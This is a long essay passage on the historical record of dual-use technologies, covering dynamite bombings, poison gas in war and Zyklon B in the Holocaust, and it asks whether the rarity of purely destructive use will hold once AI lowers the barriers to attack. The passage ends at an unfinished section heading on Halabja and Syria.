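# The historical record of dual-use technologies: why the means of mass harm are rarely used for destruction alone, and whether that will hold for AI

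## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A dual-use technology has ordinary beneficial uses, but people can also use it to cause serious harm. Chlorine makes water safe to drink, and insurgents in Iraq put it in bombs. Explosives, aircraft, biology laboratories and computer networks are also dual-use. Millions of people work with these technologies, and very few of them have tried to kill large numbers of strangers. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the first question to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". His answer was that most people are "busy" and do not want to do it.

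Manheim was speaking of terrorism, which is mostly the work of non-state actors, people or groups not directed by a government. A broader claim covers every dangerous technology and everyone who has had one, including governments. Its strong form is that people almost never use powerful technologies for indiscriminate destruction. Its weaker form is that such use is rare and has so far been small in scale. The weaker form is about the past, so a count of events can support or refute it. The strong form is also a forecast, because if people almost never do this with any tool, a more powerful one should not change much.

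The strong form of the claim is false if taken literally. In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities, and bombs of that size kill indiscriminately. Defenders of the claim mean only purely destructive use, which is intended to kill or ruin as widely as possible, with no gain sought for the user, a group or a state.

The Harvard cognitive scientist Steven Pinker has come close to defending the strong form, and he bet money on it. The astronomer Martin Rees had wagered that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020, and Pinker took the bet in 2017 for $400. As Rees recounted in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article the two wrote together, Pinker argued that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the skill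 and discipline to engineer a dangerous germ. Rees answered that even one success is too many if the damage spreads around the world. Covid-19 then did far more harm than the bet required, but the terms excluded natural pandemics. Because neither man could rule out a laboratory leak, they put off settling.

Other critics doubt that Pinker's evidence bears on the danger. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* that Pinker's trends describe the average person with average technology, while the threat comes from the most extreme person with the most extreme technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. No invention has yet destroyed the civilisation that made it, and in *The Vulnerable World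 Hypothesis* Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than to caution or wisdom: "We have just been lucky." His view is fully compatible with the weaker form of the claim.

AI has turned this into a practical dispute. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described AI as dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is, and predicted that it would let more people carry out familiar attacks. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that few people have both the skill and the wish to kill on a large scale, and that AI could bring the two together. Peter Bergen, a historian of terrorism, concluded in CTC Sentinel (2026) that terrorists had failed to build true weapons of mass destruction because the barriers were so high, and asked whether those barriers will survive AI and synthetic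 biology.

Abi Olvera interviewed laboratory practitioners for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* and came away less worried. She argued that germs are poor weapons for almost any purpose because nobody can aim or time them, and that the planning help AI offers makes bombs and cyberattacks easier too. Bergen and Olvera agree that biological attacks have been rare but disagree about why, and the forecast depends on which explanation is right.

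### Three kinds of use

We can sort the uses of a dangerous technology by the user's goal: profit, advantage for a group or a state, or destruction for its own sake.

Profit here includes money from both lawful business and crime. Mexican cartels adopted small drones as weapons to support the drug trade, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites figures showing that their recorded drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima was use for advantage, since the United States sought Japan's surrender. Clear examples of use for destruction alone are scarce, as we would expect if the claim is true. One case that comes close is the co-pilot who flew a Germanwings airliner into a French mountainside in 2015, killing all 150 people aboard, including himself. Rees's nightmare is someone with the same disposition and a more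 powerful tool, a lone biologist who thinks there are too many humans and does not care who gets infected.

The anthrax letters of 2001 are hard to classify by motive. They killed five people in the United States and carried phrases such as "Death to America", which suggests a political cause. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher for the American government. If the FBI was right, the slogans were probably a disguise, and the real motive could have been a grievance, personal gain or instability. Bostrom observes that motives also vary among malicious hackers, who have acted for ransom, for ideology and out of curiosity, sometimes doing much the same damage to the victim.

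Violence used for advantage can be as murderous as violence used for destruction alone. In 1763 the British commander Jeffery Amherst urged a subordinate to spread smallpox with infected blankets, and to try any other method that might "Extirpate this Execrable Race". He wanted to destroy a people in order to win a war. Under the definitions used here, this counts as instrumental violence, meaning violence used as a means to something else. The two world wars killed tens of millions of people, and the governments that fought them with explosives, aircraft, poison gas and finally nuclear fission all had aims beyond killing. Proving either form of the claim, even the strong one, would not make killing on that scale less likely to recur.

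Overestimating the danger of destructive use can help cause a war. Bergen traces part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003 to the false belief that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might pass them to al-Qaeda. About 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members died in the invasion and the civil war that followed, far more than terrorists have killed in any chemical or biological attack.

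### Attempts, success and severity

"Rare and small" can describe several quite different situations. A simple piece of arithmetic separates them:

**expected harm = rate of attempts × chance of success × severity**

The rate of attempts is the number of attempts in a given period, such as a year. The chance of success is the probability that an attempt works, and severity is the harm done when it does. Kempkey and colleagues use this formula for catastrophic terrorism and describe it as standard in risk assessment. *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis, Morral and colleagues, 2005) recommended that the US Department of Homeland Security define terrorism risk in a similar way, as expected annual consequences. A Combating Terrorism Center review of more than 60 articles and reports found that most of them treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, which roughly match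 the three factors in the formula.

Suppose that three countries each expect to lose ten people a year to some kind of attack. The numbers are invented.

| Country | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few attempts | 0.1 | 50% | 200 | 10 |
| Many failures | 10 | 0.5% | 200 | 10 |
| Small effects | 10 | 50% | 2 | 10 |

If would-be attackers everywhere had a tool that raised their chance of success to 50 per cent, expected deaths in the country of many failures would rise from 10 a year to 1,000. Nothing would change in the other two countries, because attackers there already succeed half the time. A tool that made every successful attack kill 200 people would raise expected deaths a hundredfold in the country of small effects and have no effect elsewhere. Neither tool would change expected deaths in the country of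 few attempts. They would rise there if more people wanted to attack, perhaps because of a new ideology or the large economic shifts that Olvera thinks could produce more disgruntled people.

The number of deaths would be a poor guide to which country one lived in, because the country of few attempts and the country of many failures each have about a 60 per cent chance of recording none over ten years. One could tell them apart only by looking at failed plots, since the first country would have about one attempt of any kind in the decade and the second about a hundred.

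Real evidence points to different factors for different weapons. Cars and knives are the best test of how many people wish to attack, because using them takes little skill. In RAND's *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks Like the One in London?* (2017), Brian Michael Jenkins noted that running over pedestrians takes little preparation, that vehicles are everywhere, and that the only requirement is "cold-blooded attackers". If such attacks are still rare, it must be mostly because few people are willing to commit them. Chemical and biological weapons look more like the country of many failures, at least on Bergen's reading, in which well-funded groups tried and achieved little. Simpler weapons can also kill more people. Bergen points out that the gunman at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, who had no training from any terrorist group, killed 49 people in 2016, about ten times as many as the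 anthrax letters did.

In his best-known thought experiment, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. He expects that many cities would then be destroyed by nihilists, extortionists, people bent on revenge and people who just wanted to see what would happen. On this view, difficulty has been the main factor preventing such attacks. He concedes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than now engage in malicious hacking. But among billions of people, even a very small fraction is many people, so anyone who holds the strong form of the claim has to explain why the fraction would be close to zero.

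The formula treats its three factors as independent, but they are not. Olvera's attackers choose whatever tool is most likely to achieve their goal, so a technology that raises the chance of success should also attract more attempts. The formula also uses average severity, which is misleading when the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that most events are small but a few are so large that they dominate the total. Pinker and Rees both accept that wars and pandemics follow this pattern. If most of the expected harm comes from an event that has never happened, a quiet century provides little evidence about how large that harm is.

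In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) modelled a real-world risk of this kind, an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group with an engineered virus. The model's six parameters include the number of people able to carry out such an attack, the share of them who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack causes an epidemic, and the deaths if it does. The baseline estimate was a 0.15 per cent chance of such an epidemic each year and 2,000 expected deaths a year. If AI systems could coach people through the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added safeguards, those figures would rise to about 1 per cent and 14,000.

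At 0.15 per cent a year, the first such epidemic would take more than six centuries on average to occur, so an empty record is what we would expect whether the risk is at the baseline or zero. The 90 per cent range around the 2,000 deaths ran from 146 to 35,000, which shows how little past events narrow the estimate.

### Four questions for each case

The way to make progress is to look at technologies one at a time, in enough detail to see which factor was small. Four questions do most of that work:

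- How many people had access to the technology?
- What did they use it for?
- Who tried to do worse?
- What stopped them?

Access has to be established first, because not using a technology shows restraint only in people who could have used it. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom notes that no non-state actor is believed ever to have had one. The absence of nuclear terrorism is therefore no evidence about what a terrorist with a bomb would do. Where many people have had access, their number can be used to calculate a base rate, which is how often an event has happened among comparable people, places or years, used as a starting estimate for the future. Ten attacks would be alarming if a thousand people had access, but would come close to the strong form of the claim if ten million did.

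Those people are hard to count. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans could misuse the published genome of a virus. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone, and the other estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice someone working at night. The same handful of attacks would imply a much higher rate of misuse under the lower estimate.

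Sorting the uses of a technology by purpose, whether profit, advantage or destruction, keeps a long list of deaths in war from being mistaken for evidence about people who want destruction for its own sake. The search for people who tried to do worse must include failed attempts and plots that the police broke up, because these help show whether few people tried or many tried and few succeeded. These cases are also the most likely to be missing from the record, since an attacker who gives up in private leaves no trace.

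The hardest question to answer is what stopped them, and the evidence is especially thin for biology. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, too few to show whether lack of knowledge is the real barrier. A person may never have wanted to attack, may have found a gun easier, may have lacked the practical skill, or may have been caught. AI could supply some of the missing skill, but it would have much less effect on a person who was never interested.

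## Dynamite

Dynamite is a good first case because for decades ordinary people could buy it and needed little training to misuse it. The Swedish chemist Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867. Until then miners and tunnel builders had depended on black powder, because liquid nitroglycerin, though much stronger, kept killing the people who handled it. Dynamite was a solid form of nitroglycerin that workers could carry and store far more safely.

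Nobel sold dynamite as an industrial product. Lundström, in *Alfred Nobel’s dynamite companies*, describes him touring Britain in 1868 with a suitcase full of dynamite, giving blasting demonstrations in the mining districts and inviting the press to watch. Within ten years he had a stake in 16 explosives factories in 14 countries. Output at his German works rose from 11 tonnes in 1867 to 3,150 tonnes in 1874, according to the Nobel Prize organisation's *Amount of Dynamite Produced in Krümmel*.

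Dynamite was used mostly for construction, mining and quarrying. *Production of Explosives in the United States during the Calendar Year 1934* (Adams and Erwin, 1935) breaks down by use the American sales of high explosives, a class that includes dynamite. Excluding special types made for coal mines, railway and other construction accounted for 46 per cent of sales, metal mining 22, quarrying 17, coal mining 11 and all other uses 4.

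Bombers used a tiny share of the explosives sold in the United States. In 1920 American buyers bought about 128,000 tonnes of industrial explosives other than black powder, according to the U.S. Bureau of Mines' *Apparent Consumption of Industrial Explosives and Blasting Agents in the United States* (1976). Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, reports 216 bombings by anarchists and trade unionists in the United States between 1867 and 1934. Even if each bomb had contained 50 kilograms, together they would have used about 11 tonnes, less than a ten-thousandth of what industry bought in 1920 alone. Weight is a crude measure, since a few kilograms can kill a crowd. But sales on this scale mean that a great many people handled explosives at work, and bombings would still be rare by comparison if the true number were several times higher.

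Armies used dynamite too. In *Maybe there's a pattern here?*, dynomight notes that both sides had it in the Franco-Prussian war of 1870–71 and that Nobel showed little concern. He told the peace activist Bertha von Suttner that he would like to invent something so destructive that war became impossible. He was hoping for what strategists now call deterrence, which is restraint out of fear of retaliation.

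### What the bombers wanted

The Fenians, Irish nationalists with a base in the United States, ran one of the first dynamite campaigns. Kenna, in *‘One skilled scientist is worth an army’*, traces their reasoning to an accident. In 1867 Fenians used gunpowder to blow open the wall of Clerkenwell Prison in London and free one of their leaders, but they used too much and killed twelve people. William Gladstone, the British prime minister, later said publicly that the explosion had convinced him to address the Irish question, and some Fenians concluded that fear worked. One veteran, John Devoy, held that Britain's consideration of Irish grievances had to be "wrung from her fear".

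The Irish nationalist bombers wanted to frighten Britain without putting Ireland through another uprising. Whelehan writes in *The Dynamiters* that they targeted symbolic public buildings. In January 1885 three bombs went off at almost the same time in the House of Commons, Westminster Hall and the Tower of London. The Commons chamber was empty, and the bombs injured few people. The whole campaign, from 1881 to 1885, produced about twenty explosions and killed four people.

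Some of that low toll was luck or incompetence. Many of the bombs failed, and one attack on the London Underground in 1883 injured 70 people. Jensen (2015) notes in *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914* that the Fenians disagreed about whether to attack civilians. James Stephens, the movement's founder, called the idea of a terror campaign wicked, and Whelehan finds that it met more opposition than enthusiasm among Irish nationalists. Unlike a lone attacker, a group that depends on supporters has a reason to limit the killing.

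The anarchists were more loosely organized and had more enemies. The historian Jensen puts the toll of attacks by real or alleged anarchists outside Russia between 1878 and 1914 at more than 220 dead and 750 injured. This total, the best available, includes people killed with guns and daggers. *The Pre-1914 Anarchist “Lone Wolf” Terrorist and Governmental Responses* (Jensen, 2014) reports hundreds of violent incidents, nearly all carried out by individuals or very small groups. That is roughly one death per attack, perhaps fewer.

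Russia was far worse. Jensen thinks that including it might bring the total above 1,000, but this looks low compared with figures he cited earlier. *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s* (Jensen, 2009) reports that political killers murdered 4,000 people in Russia in 1906 and 1907, and that anarchists were responsible for at least half of these deaths if the historian Anna Geifman's estimates are right. The Russian state had partly collapsed after the 1905 revolution, and much of this violence looked like civil war.

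Anarchists elsewhere wanted publicity. Their victims before 1914 included five heads of state or their consorts and three heads of government. Cheap newspapers reported each attack to millions of readers, some of whom copied it. Leon Czolgosz, who shot President McKinley in 1901, had been fascinated by press reports of the Italian king's assassination a year earlier. American Heritage's *Terrorism Revisited* quotes a letter printed in a Chicago anarchist newspaper in 1885, which claimed that dynamite "beats a bushel of ballots all hollow". The following year, someone in the city's Haymarket threw a bomb at police who had come to break up a labour meeting, killing one officer outright and fatally wounding seven more.

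Bombers could choose a crowd as a symbolic target. In 1893 a bomber killed twenty people at the Barcelona opera house. Overland describes the attack as a reprisal for an anarchist's execution. Three years later a bomb killed twelve people at a religious procession in the same city. The governor and the military commander were marching at the front, but the bomb fell at the back, among ordinary people and children as young as six. Nobody knows for certain who threw it or why, but Jensen presumes the bomber saw the Church as an arm of the Spanish state.

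The deadliest anarchist bomb exploded on Wall Street in September 1920, killing 33 people by Jensen's count and 30 to 40 by other published counts. Another bomb killed 21 people in a Milan theatre in 1921. Most of these attacks count as instrumental violence, because the bombers wanted revenge, publicity or revolution. The "motiveless" terror that Jensen describes in Russia is harder to judge, because some anarchists there attacked people merely for seeming well off, with very little political aim.

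### Bath School

Andrew Kehoe came much closer to using explosives purely for destruction. He was a farmer in Bath Township, Michigan, who served as treasurer of the local school board and did repairs in the school building. He resented the taxes that paid for the school, had lost a local election and was close to losing his farm. On 18 May 1927, after murdering his wife, he set off explosives he had hidden under the school. He then blew up his truck outside, killing himself and several others, including people who had come to help. He killed 38 children and several adults in all. Police found a large amount of unexploded material under another part of the building, so he had evidently meant to kill many more.

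Kehoe made no demands and spoke for no cause. He had a grievance against his neighbours, but killing their children could gain him nothing. American farmers commonly used explosives to clear stumps, so buying them was unremarkable. Very many people could have done what he did, but almost none are known to have tried. Neither skill nor supply limited them, so the small factor in the risk formula must have been the rate of attempts.

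Most definitions of terrorism require a political aim, and Kehoe had none, so a count of terrorist attacks will leave out some of the people who come closest to wanting destruction for its own sake. Jensen, for example, quotes a description of the Wall Street bombing as the deadliest act of terrorism in American history before 1995, but Kehoe killed more people than the number Jensen gives for Wall Street.

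### Open and closed revolutions

The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin has built a general theory on the history of dynamite. *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, a summary of her book *Power to the People*, distinguishes closed technological revolutions from open ones. In a closed revolution, governments and scientific elites can limit access because the technology is expensive, difficult to develop and secret. Her examples are nuclear weapons and radar. In an open revolution, companies sell the technology to the public, and hobbyists and ordinary customers find new uses for it. Dynamite spread this way, and she argues that digital technology is now doing the same.

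Her main evidence is a set of 1,291 reported bombings. Hammes, who reviewed the book, says the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. Attacks seem to have followed supply, as her theory predicts. But factories tended to stand near mines, railways and industrial cities, where labour conflict was also worst. A 150-mile radius around each factory would also cover much of industrial Europe. A better test would compare the same region before and after a factory opened.

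Cronin uses dynamite and her other main historical case, the Kalashnikov rifle, to list what violent groups look for in a weapon. They want it to be cheap, effective, and easy to get, use, carry and hide. It also helps if the weapon has symbolic force and works in many settings. These groups seldom adopt the newest technology, and instead find unexpected uses for technology that is already common and dependable.

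The anarchists fit this pattern even better than her theory requires. Jensen points out that daggers and pistols were often more practical and lethal for them than dynamite, despite the apocalyptic talk about explosives at the time. Jihadist groups have since similarly preferred guns and conventional bombs.

The Kalashnikov fits the theory less neatly. Stiles (2023), in *SWJ Book Review − Power to the People*, notes that Cronin treats its invention as a closed revolution because it began as a Soviet army weapon. But it became the most widely distributed firearm in history once factories in the Soviet bloc, Egypt and China mass-produced it. A technology may therefore be closed only temporarily. How long it stays closed depends on how hard it is to copy, and a rifle is far easier to copy than a nuclear weapon.

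Cronin concludes that today's potentially lethal digital tools have more in common with dynamite than with nuclear weapons. She is surely right about access, since anyone can order a small drone online, but the comparison is weaker on harm. Reviewing her book *Power to the People* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Matthew Ormsbee called it "a significant leap" to reason from an explosive and an assault rifle to social media and 3D printing. Dynamite and rifles do their damage directly, whereas a social network mostly helps people recruit and organise.

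Software also spreads more easily than dynamite. Someone had to manufacture each stick of dynamite and carry it to its target, and it exploded only once. A program can be copied at almost no cost, so governments have no equivalent of the explosives factory to watch. Advanced AI has features of both open and closed revolutions. Training a leading model takes the money and expertise of a closed revolution, but once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download and run it.

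Dynamite's record is reassuring partly because the damage one person could do with a bomb was limited. A digital tool that spread as widely as dynamite but lacked that limit could do far more harm, even if the share of people willing to misuse it stayed just as small.

### What explosives laws changed

Britain passed a law against the criminal use of explosives in April 1883, a few weeks after a bomb exploded among the government offices in Whitehall. Germany, Austria and Belgium followed within about three years. Hammes, summarising Cronin, credits regulation with reducing dynamite bombings in Europe, and contrasts Europe with the United States, which failed to regulate. By 1908 the *New York Times* was reporting about one bombing a month in Chicago.

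Jensen gives the laws less credit. He thinks anarchist violence declined in France and Italy mainly because workers gained unions and other peaceful outlets, and because governments stopped treating the attackers as a grand political threat. In 1912 the Italian prime minister, Giovanni Giolitti, kept a would-be assassin's picture out of most newspapers. Better police intelligence also helped. Spain passed special laws against anarchist violence in 1894 and 1896 and enforced them brutally, but the attacks resumed within a few years.

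Britain passed explosives laws early and largely escaped the bombings of the 1890s, but its organised labour movement, the largest in the world, and its unusually good detective force could also explain this. Belgium legislated early too, and anarchists still bombed it. The laws probably made dynamite riskier to misuse, but it is hard to say how many attacks they prevented.

The United States required federal licences for explosives dealers from 1970. In April 1995 Timothy McVeigh, a former soldier who wanted revenge on the federal government, avoided these controls by building a bomb largely from ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser. He destroyed a federal office building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people, about five times Jensen's death toll for the Wall Street bombing. His attack was instrumental because it had a political aim, but someone with Kehoe's motives could have bought the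 same fertiliser.

Lawmakers proposed adding tracers to explosives and treating ammonium nitrate to make it harder to detonate. This was difficult because the chemical had so many lawful buyers. Farmers spread it on their fields, and products based on it made up about 97 per cent of the industrial explosives used in the country in 1991. The US Geological Survey's *2006 Minerals Yearbook* (2007) recorded that a bill on the secure handling of ammonium nitrate was still before Congress eleven years after the bombing. American industry bought 3.16 million tonnes of explosives in 2006, mostly for mining coal. Congress passed a version of the bill in December 2007.

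## Poison gas

The ammonium nitrate in McVeigh's bomb is made from ammonia, which industry produces by a process the German chemist Fritz Haber worked out shortly before the First World War. The process takes nitrogen from the air, and fertiliser made with it has since helped to feed billions of people. The physicist Max von Laue called the result "bread from air", but the Fritz Haber Institute records that its main use at first was "gunpowder from air". A British blockade had cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, and without a substitute the German army would have run out of explosives early in the war.

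Haber believed that a scientist should serve mankind in peace and his country in war. When the fighting in the west settled into trenches, he proposed attacking with chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical. On 22 April 1915 German troops released more than 150 tonnes of it near Ypres in Belgium. Fitzgerald (2008), in *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I*, reports that the attack killed more than 1,000 French and Algerian soldiers and wounded about 4,000. The German generals had doubted the weapon, so they had too few troops ready to exploit the gap it opened.

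Haber wanted Germany to win, and he called gas humane because he expected it to shorten the war. In 1917 he advised General Erich Ludendorff not to introduce mustard gas unless Germany could win within a year, because he expected its enemies to be making their own by then. Germany introduced it anyway, and by the following summer the French were producing it too.

By the end of the war, chemical shells made up about half of German artillery fire and a fifth of American artillery fire. Fitzgerald gives totals of more than 1.3 million gas casualties and about 90,000 deaths. But Faith (2016), in *Gas Warfare*, finds dependable data for only four countries (France, Germany, Britain and the United States), which together had about 496,000 casualties. The rest of the usual total comes from rough estimates.

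If the totals are about right, some 7 per cent of gas casualties died, and gas caused about one in a hundred of the war's deaths. Masks were a large part of the reason so few died. The troops at Ypres had none, but within a year armies were issuing effective ones, and a typical attack did less harm. Civilians near the front often had no masks. Officials counted about 5,200 civilian gas casualties, but Fitzgerald thinks that figure is much too low.

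More than 5,500 scientists and technicians and tens of thousands of factory workers helped make these weapons. They worked for governments that wanted to win, and all of this killing was a means to that end.

### Why armies held back after 1939

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but let states keep them. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany promised each other not to use gas first. Few people trusted such promises, and most of the major powers built up large stocks, as the Arms Control Association's *Chemical Weapons* notes. Yet apart from a few isolated incidents, the major powers did not use gas against each other on the battlefield. Historians and political scientists explain this by deterrence, moral and legal opposition to gas, and the habits of the armed forces.

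Deterrence is the simplest explanation, and good evidence supports it. Churchill promised Stalin that if Germany used gas on Soviet troops, Britain would use it on Germany. War History Online's *Why Wasn’t Poison Gas Used In WWII?* quotes his instruction to the chiefs of staff to prepare for "drenching the German cities with gas on the largest possible scale". Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, finds that fear of Allied retaliation had a significant influence on at least the German armed forces. The British army also feared retaliation. In 1942 it preferred to ignore convincing reports that Japan was using gas in China, because a British response might have brought gas attacks on India.

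Deterrence explains much less in the Pacific. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, point out that the United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels, where it would have been very effective and Japan could not have retaliated in kind. They also list later wars in which armies held back from gas without facing a threat of retaliation in kind, including Korea, Algeria and Vietnam. Korea and Algeria may not belong on that list, since SIPRI's *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971) includes both in its catalogue of instances and allegations of chemical warfare.

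Germany's behaviour in defeat is also puzzling, because by the spring of 1945 Hitler had little left to lose and threats should have stopped working. Instead the army became more careful, moving its chemical stocks away from the advancing Allies to avoid any incident that might look like an attack. When an accident at a depot in April contaminated the surrounding area, the army proposed telling the Allies where the stocks were. Hitler refused, but he did not start a gas war.

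Price and Tannenwald also ask why fear of retaliation should have prevented the use of gas when it did not prevent the firebombing of cities or submarine attacks on merchant ships, which also invited retaliation in kind. They answer that governments had already come to see gas as different. A norm against use is a shared expectation that a weapon must not be used, and people call it a taboo when they feel that it holds whatever the advantage of using the weapon.

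Price (1995), in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, argues that explaining the stigma against gas requires tracing how people came to treat it as illegitimate. He and Tannenwald describe that history as a series of accidents. In 1899 diplomats at The Hague banned shells filled with asphyxiating gas, largely because no such shells existed and the ban seemed unimportant. After the First World War the American and British chemical industries exaggerated what gas would do in the next war to win tariffs, and the gas-warfare departments did the same to avoid being closed. The public believed them and demanded a ban. At a conference in Washington in 1921–22 the American secretary of state pushed one through against the advice of his own experts' committee. The resulting treaty never came into force, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

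*Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyses a rare direct test of the norm's strength, a 1944 survey of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii. The survey took place at the height of a war against an enemy that had itself used gas. About 24 per cent of the soldiers favoured using gas first, and 67 per cent favoured using it only in retaliation. Most therefore accepted a rule against first use, but only about one in ten rejected gas altogether, so for most of them it was hardly a taboo in the strict sense. Soldiers whom the army had exposed to tear gas in training were less willing to support using gas, which suggests that personal experience mattered as well as law.

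Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, argues that each armed service has a favoured way of fighting and neglects weapons that do not fit it. British army officers disliked gas because it complicated the battlefield and brought in civilian chemists. The Royal Air Force preferred explosives and incendiaries, and in 1944 the chiefs of staff did not want to give up conventional bomb loads for gas. German doctrine depended on fast movement, which gas would have slowed.

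Legro tests this by comparing gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians, which governments had also hoped to limit. He asks what happened when someone broke a limit by accident. After German aircraft bombed London by mistake in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin, as air force commanders had long wanted to do. When Polish troops used mustard gas at the Jaslo bridge in 1939 and killed several Germans, the German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it. In 1943 German bombs hit an American ship carrying mustard gas in the Italian port of Bari. The raid killed about 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, many of them through contaminated air and water, and the Allies tried to cover it up.

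This comparison is the best evidence in the debate, because it explains why one limit held while two others collapsed. It is weaker evidence against fear as the explanation, since officers who feared a gas war would also have hushed up these incidents. General Franz Halder stopped the German foreign ministry from publicising the Jaslo attack, apparently because he feared a gas war. Better evidence for Legro is that in 1944, when India was no longer in danger, the British chiefs still refused to accept that Japan had used gas. But a doctrine of fast attack cannot explain why Germany did not use gas once it was on the defensive and could have slowed its enemies with it.

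Deterrence was probably the main restraint in Europe, while the norm against gas and the armed services' dislike of it mattered more in the Pacific. These restraints also strengthened one another. Price and Tannenwald argue that legal and moral opposition between the wars kept armies from making gas a standard weapon, and an army unprepared for gas war has more reason to fear one. All of these restraints acted on governments and their armed forces, whereas a person acting alone has no cities to protect and no general staff that might object.

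### Opponents who could not reply

Italy used gas in Ethiopia from 1935, and Japan used it in China from 1937. Neither the Ethiopians nor the Chinese could retaliate with gas, so deterrence theory would predict its use against them. The norm against gas was also weaker in these wars. The 1899 declaration had bound its signatories only in wars with one another, and Price and Tannenwald describe how European governments came to associate the ban with wars between "civilised" nations. Italy used this idea openly, claiming that Ethiopia had not shown itself worthy of being called civilised.

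Other governments did little to enforce the rule. When Britain heard in late 1940 that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia again, the War Office decided not to publicize any attack. It feared that complaining without retaliating would make Britain look afraid and encourage Germany. Governments also did little when Egypt bombed Yemeni villages with gas between 1963 and 1967, killing about 1,500 people according to the Arms Control Association.

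### Zyklon B

Hitler had said publicly that he was against using chemical weapons first. His government nevertheless murdered about a million people with a commercial pesticide.

Zyklon B was a form of hydrogen cyanide that the German company Degesch sold for killing insects and rats. Hayes (2009), in *Degesch and Zyklon B*, finds that even between 1939 and 1945 its main uses were fumigating barracks, uniforms, vehicles and ships, and protecting stored food. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Gassing Victims in the Holocaust*, staff at Auschwitz used it only for pest control until the end of August 1941, when they began using it to kill people, first experimentally and then routinely.

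Most of the victims were Jews, and most of them died at Auschwitz. Fandom's online encyclopedia article *Zyklon B* puts the total number of victims at roughly a million, while BASF's *Chemical Warfare Agents and Zyklon B* puts it at far more than a million. BASF is a successor to I.G. Farben, the chemical conglomerate that owned 42.5 per cent of Degesch.

The murders used only a small part of the supply. By Fandom's figures, distributors sold 729 tonnes of Zyklon B in Germany from 1942 to 1944, of which 56 tonnes went to concentration camps. Auschwitz received 23.8 tonnes and used 6 of them for fumigation. The remaining 18 tonnes or so were about 2.4 per cent of German sales. The share of a product that people misuse is therefore a very poor guide to how many people it will kill. Judged only by how customers used it, Zyklon B, like dynamite, would have seemed overwhelmingly beneficial.

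The ordinary uses also helped to hide the murders. Barracks and camps did need fumigating, so an order for gas from the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the camps, could pass for pest control. Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied Auschwitz, presumably sold the gas for profit. In a statement held by The National Archives in London, he said that nobody had ever told him of any use against human beings and that he had not known the SS was his best customer. A British military court convicted him of knowingly supplying the gas for murder, and he was hanged in 1946.

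A pesticide became a means of genocide because a functioning state could identify its victims, transport them by rail, build the chambers and pay the supplier. The chemistry was easy by comparison, and the killers could have managed without the pesticide. They used engine exhaust at Treblinka, Belzec and Sobibor, and they shot enormous numbers of people in the occupied Soviet Union.

The restraints that had worked on the battlefield did not protect these victims. They could not retaliate, and the SS concealed the killing, which limited outside pressure. Mass murder also did not disrupt the SS's work, because it was part of that work.

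Whether the Nazis' use of gas to murder Jews was purely destructive depends on what we count as a gain. Nazi leaders falsely believed that Jews were a danger to the German people and that killing them would make Germany stronger. They also stole their victims' property. By the definition used here, the genocide was violence for a group's supposed advantage, as was Amherst's plan to spread smallpox.

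There is a serious case against classifying the Nazi genocide this way, because the death of every Jew within reach had become an end in itself. Amherst's enemies could in principle have ended the war by surrendering, but the Nazis made no demand that their Jewish victims could have met. They kept killing while they were losing the war, even though the killing used trains and destroyed labour that the army needed.

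If we accept that argument, both forms of the claim fail, because a government used a dual-use technology for destruction on a large scale, killing a million people. If we instead count the genocide as a use for advantage, the claim still holds, but "gain" then includes benefits that the killers only imagined. If we stretched the definition a little further, to include a sect that kills to purify the world, almost no mass murder could count against the claim. The definition should include only gains sought for a user, group or state, even if the belief in those gains is deluded. Even then, people whom a powerful group has decided to destroy can take no reassurance from the claim.

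### From Halabja to Syria

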